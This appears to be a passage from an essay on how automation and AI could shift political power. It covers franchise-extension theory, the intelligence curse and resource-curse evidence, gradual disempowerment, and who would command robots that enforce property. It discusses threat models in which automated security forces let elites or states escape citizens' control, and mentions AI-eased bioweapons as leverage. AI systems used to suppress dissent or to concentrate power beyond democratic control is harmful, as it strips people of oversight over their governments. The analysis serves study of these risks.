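| 30% | 5.7 | No, the rich must extend the vote |
| 60% | 6.2 | Yes |
| 90% | 6.8 | Yes |

The payments are enough to prevent revolution if revolution is possible in more than about 47% of years. If poor people could threaten revolution nearly all the time, the rich would rarely be safe enough to stop paying, so the poor would get welfare but no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy. Britain and France, where workers were less organized, extended the vote.

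Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill after years of riots, said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The next major reform followed the Hyde Park riots of 1866 and expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and inequality fell, as the theory predicts.

Other explanations are that elites' values changed, that rival politicians wanted new supporters, or that the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three played a part, especially in winning women the vote.

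Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by revolutions in nearby countries and countries with similar languages rather than by riots at home, because the same political conflict could cause both riots and reform. These revolutions strongly predicted extensions of the vote. War had some effect, while rising income and education explained little. The results are good evidence that revolutions abroad led to reform, but it is less clear why. News of a revolution could have frightened governments or encouraged reformers.

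Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause and gives more weight to mass armies, taxes and employers' need for educated workers. One piece of evidence is that countries where many citizens own guns are not especially democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet rebels needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a crude test of a theory about riots and strikes, which depend more on numbers and organization than on guns.

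### If revolt became hopeless

The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied this theory to AI in 2021. As Trammell and Patel summarize the argument, industrialization gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organize. If AI takes that power away, workers will lose their political power too. Owners could automate the suppression of protests, and they would have more to lose from democracy if most voters lived on welfare payments and wanted larger ones.

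In the numerical example, suppose automation makes poor people's work worthless and the ten rich people receive the whole output of 1,000. Democracy with a 40% tax would give each poor person only 4, while a revolution would still give them 6. The vote would no longer be enough to prevent a revolution unless the government could tax at 60% or more, which is harder if capital can move abroad. With a 40% tax, poor people would prefer the vote only if a revolution destroyed more than 64% of the economy, though they would prefer even a very destructive revolution to having nothing.

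Automation gives poor people a stronger reason to revolt. The rich could safely refuse them both votes and payments only if a revolt had no chance of success. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore depends on robots being able to stop a revolution, not just on the loss of jobs.

Whether voters would lose power also depends on whether elites could take back the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume they can't, because excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed, though they acknowledge that coups happen. Their theory explains why elites once gave up power, but voters in a democracy already have some control over the government that would buy the robots. They could lose that control, but they wouldn't lose it automatically when employers stopped needing them.

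Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from work. They suggest that it may consist either in "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction". AI could give many people the second kind of power, for example by making it easier to engineer a biological weapon. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid $100,000 a year would be committing a crime, but Trammell and Patel regard this as a political obstacle, not a technological one.

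They hope societies can find a way to leave everyone with enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to cripple the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once they stopped doing physical work.

One of the writers of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) objected in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that biological weapons kill people but don't harm machines, so a state that relied more on machines would have less to fear from such weapons. The commenter argued that if people could cause great destruction, a government would have a reason to keep the population small and tightly controlled. The commenter also expects police to use AI to spot dissent before it spreads.

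This objection is strong, and relying on destruction has another problem. A strike gains power as more people join, which favors causes with wide support. A virus gives one extremist as much power as a million moderate voters, and nobody can call it off once an agreement is reached. Widely available drones have a similar drawback. Von Knebel thinks they might keep governments wary of their citizens but notes that they would also arm dangerous groups.

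### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies will neglect ordinary people once those people are no longer a source of profit. They compare AGI to natural resources. A government that gets its money from oil has less need for educated, healthy taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for schools or listen to citizens. In an earlier essay that he now calls out of date, Drago argued that AGI is more like fossil fuels than inventions such as the steam engine, because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few companies will control it.

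Some evidence supports the comparison. The Gulf states have become rich without becoming democratic, and von Knebel cites research finding that oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarian rule. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil wealth was associated with less democracy across 113 countries.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that countries with oil may be less democratic for other reasons. When they followed individual countries over long periods, they found that relying more on oil and minerals did not make a country more authoritarian. Michael Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments in many oil-producing countries took control of revenue that had gone to foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

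If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect on political power depends on who receives the money. An oil state often owns its oil, so its rulers can pay for police and palaces without taxing anyone. AI income goes mainly to private companies, which governments have to tax. The oil comparison may therefore fit the United States less well than it would fit a country whose government owned the AI systems. But a government could also come to depend on a few companies instead of on its citizens.

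Some oil states, such as those in the Gulf, provide services to their citizens. Von Knebel suggests that such dictatorships could be the most stable kind because they would have popular support. People could therefore be fairly well off and still have no say in government.

Von Knebel describes Boix's theory that elites who own land or oil fear democracy because they can't move their wealth out of voters' reach. Factory owners fear it less because they can threaten to leave, which limits how much voters can tax them. If AI capital is as mobile as Trammell and Patel expect, its owners would have less reason than oil rulers to oppose elections, partly because voters could take so little from them.

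### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry that powerful people could stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the powerful could lose control too, as people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a coup or a hostile AI system. All three serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, voters and officials. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and losing influence over one makes it harder to correct the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people.

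The comment on Trammell and Patel's essay applies this to the state. People now control governments partly because officials think through decisions, people staff the security forces, citizens can revolt and voters can remove leaders. According to the comment, states will become less dependent on people in all these ways at about the same time as the labor share falls.

That timing is the weakest part of the argument. A country could automate its factories and still require by law that judges, police commanders and army officers be human. But if machines did these jobs better, the law would make the state less effective, and a government that feared a rival's automated army might repeal it. Governments would then automate the state to keep up with each other, even if none of them wanted to weaken its own citizens.

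### Who enforces property?

The growth models largely leave out political power. They calculate how much income goes to capital, and they assume that whoever owns a machine will keep it. Steedman's price equations make the same assumption. But ownership depends on someone being able to stop other people from taking the machines.

In the 1844 manuscripts, Marx quoted the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who wrote that even capital acquired without theft or fraud needs legislation to protect its inheritance. Marx also quoted Smith's observation that inheriting a fortune does not necessarily bring political power, but does directly bring the power to buy labor and its products. When machines do the work of guards and soldiers, a fortune could buy an army unless the law prevents it.

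In Steedman's economy of 100 people, ten owners receive all 100 consumption goods. If robots enforced the law there and an elected government commanded them, the other 90 people could vote to share the goods equally, one each. If the owners commanded the robots, the 90 might get nothing. If a dictator or the company that built the robots commanded them, even the owners might have to hand over most of their income to keep their machines. The economy would produce the same goods at the same rate of profit in every case.
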